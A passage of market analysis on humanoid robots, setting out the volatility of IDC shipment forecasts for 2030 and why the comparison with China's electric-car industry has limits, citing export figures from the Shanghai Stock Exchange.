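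Forecasts have nevertheless risen quickly. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. By September, IDC had raised its forecast by almost half, to over 750,000. SAG expects about half a million. A forecast that can change this much in five months is a poor basis for judging who will dominate the market in 2030.

Morgan Stanley compares China's humanoid industry with its electric-car industry a decade ago, and expects humanoids to become the next major driver of machinery exports within five to ten years. They are still far from that, since China exported $1.675 billion worth of robots of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), more than twice what the world spent on humanoids in six months. The comparison with electric cars supports the idea that state backing, local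 suppliers and fierce competition can make a complicated machine cheap. But electric cars replaced something that millions of people already bought and knew how to use, so a lower price was enough to attract many customers. Humanoids won't sell on that scale until they can do a job well enough to be worth buying even at a low price.
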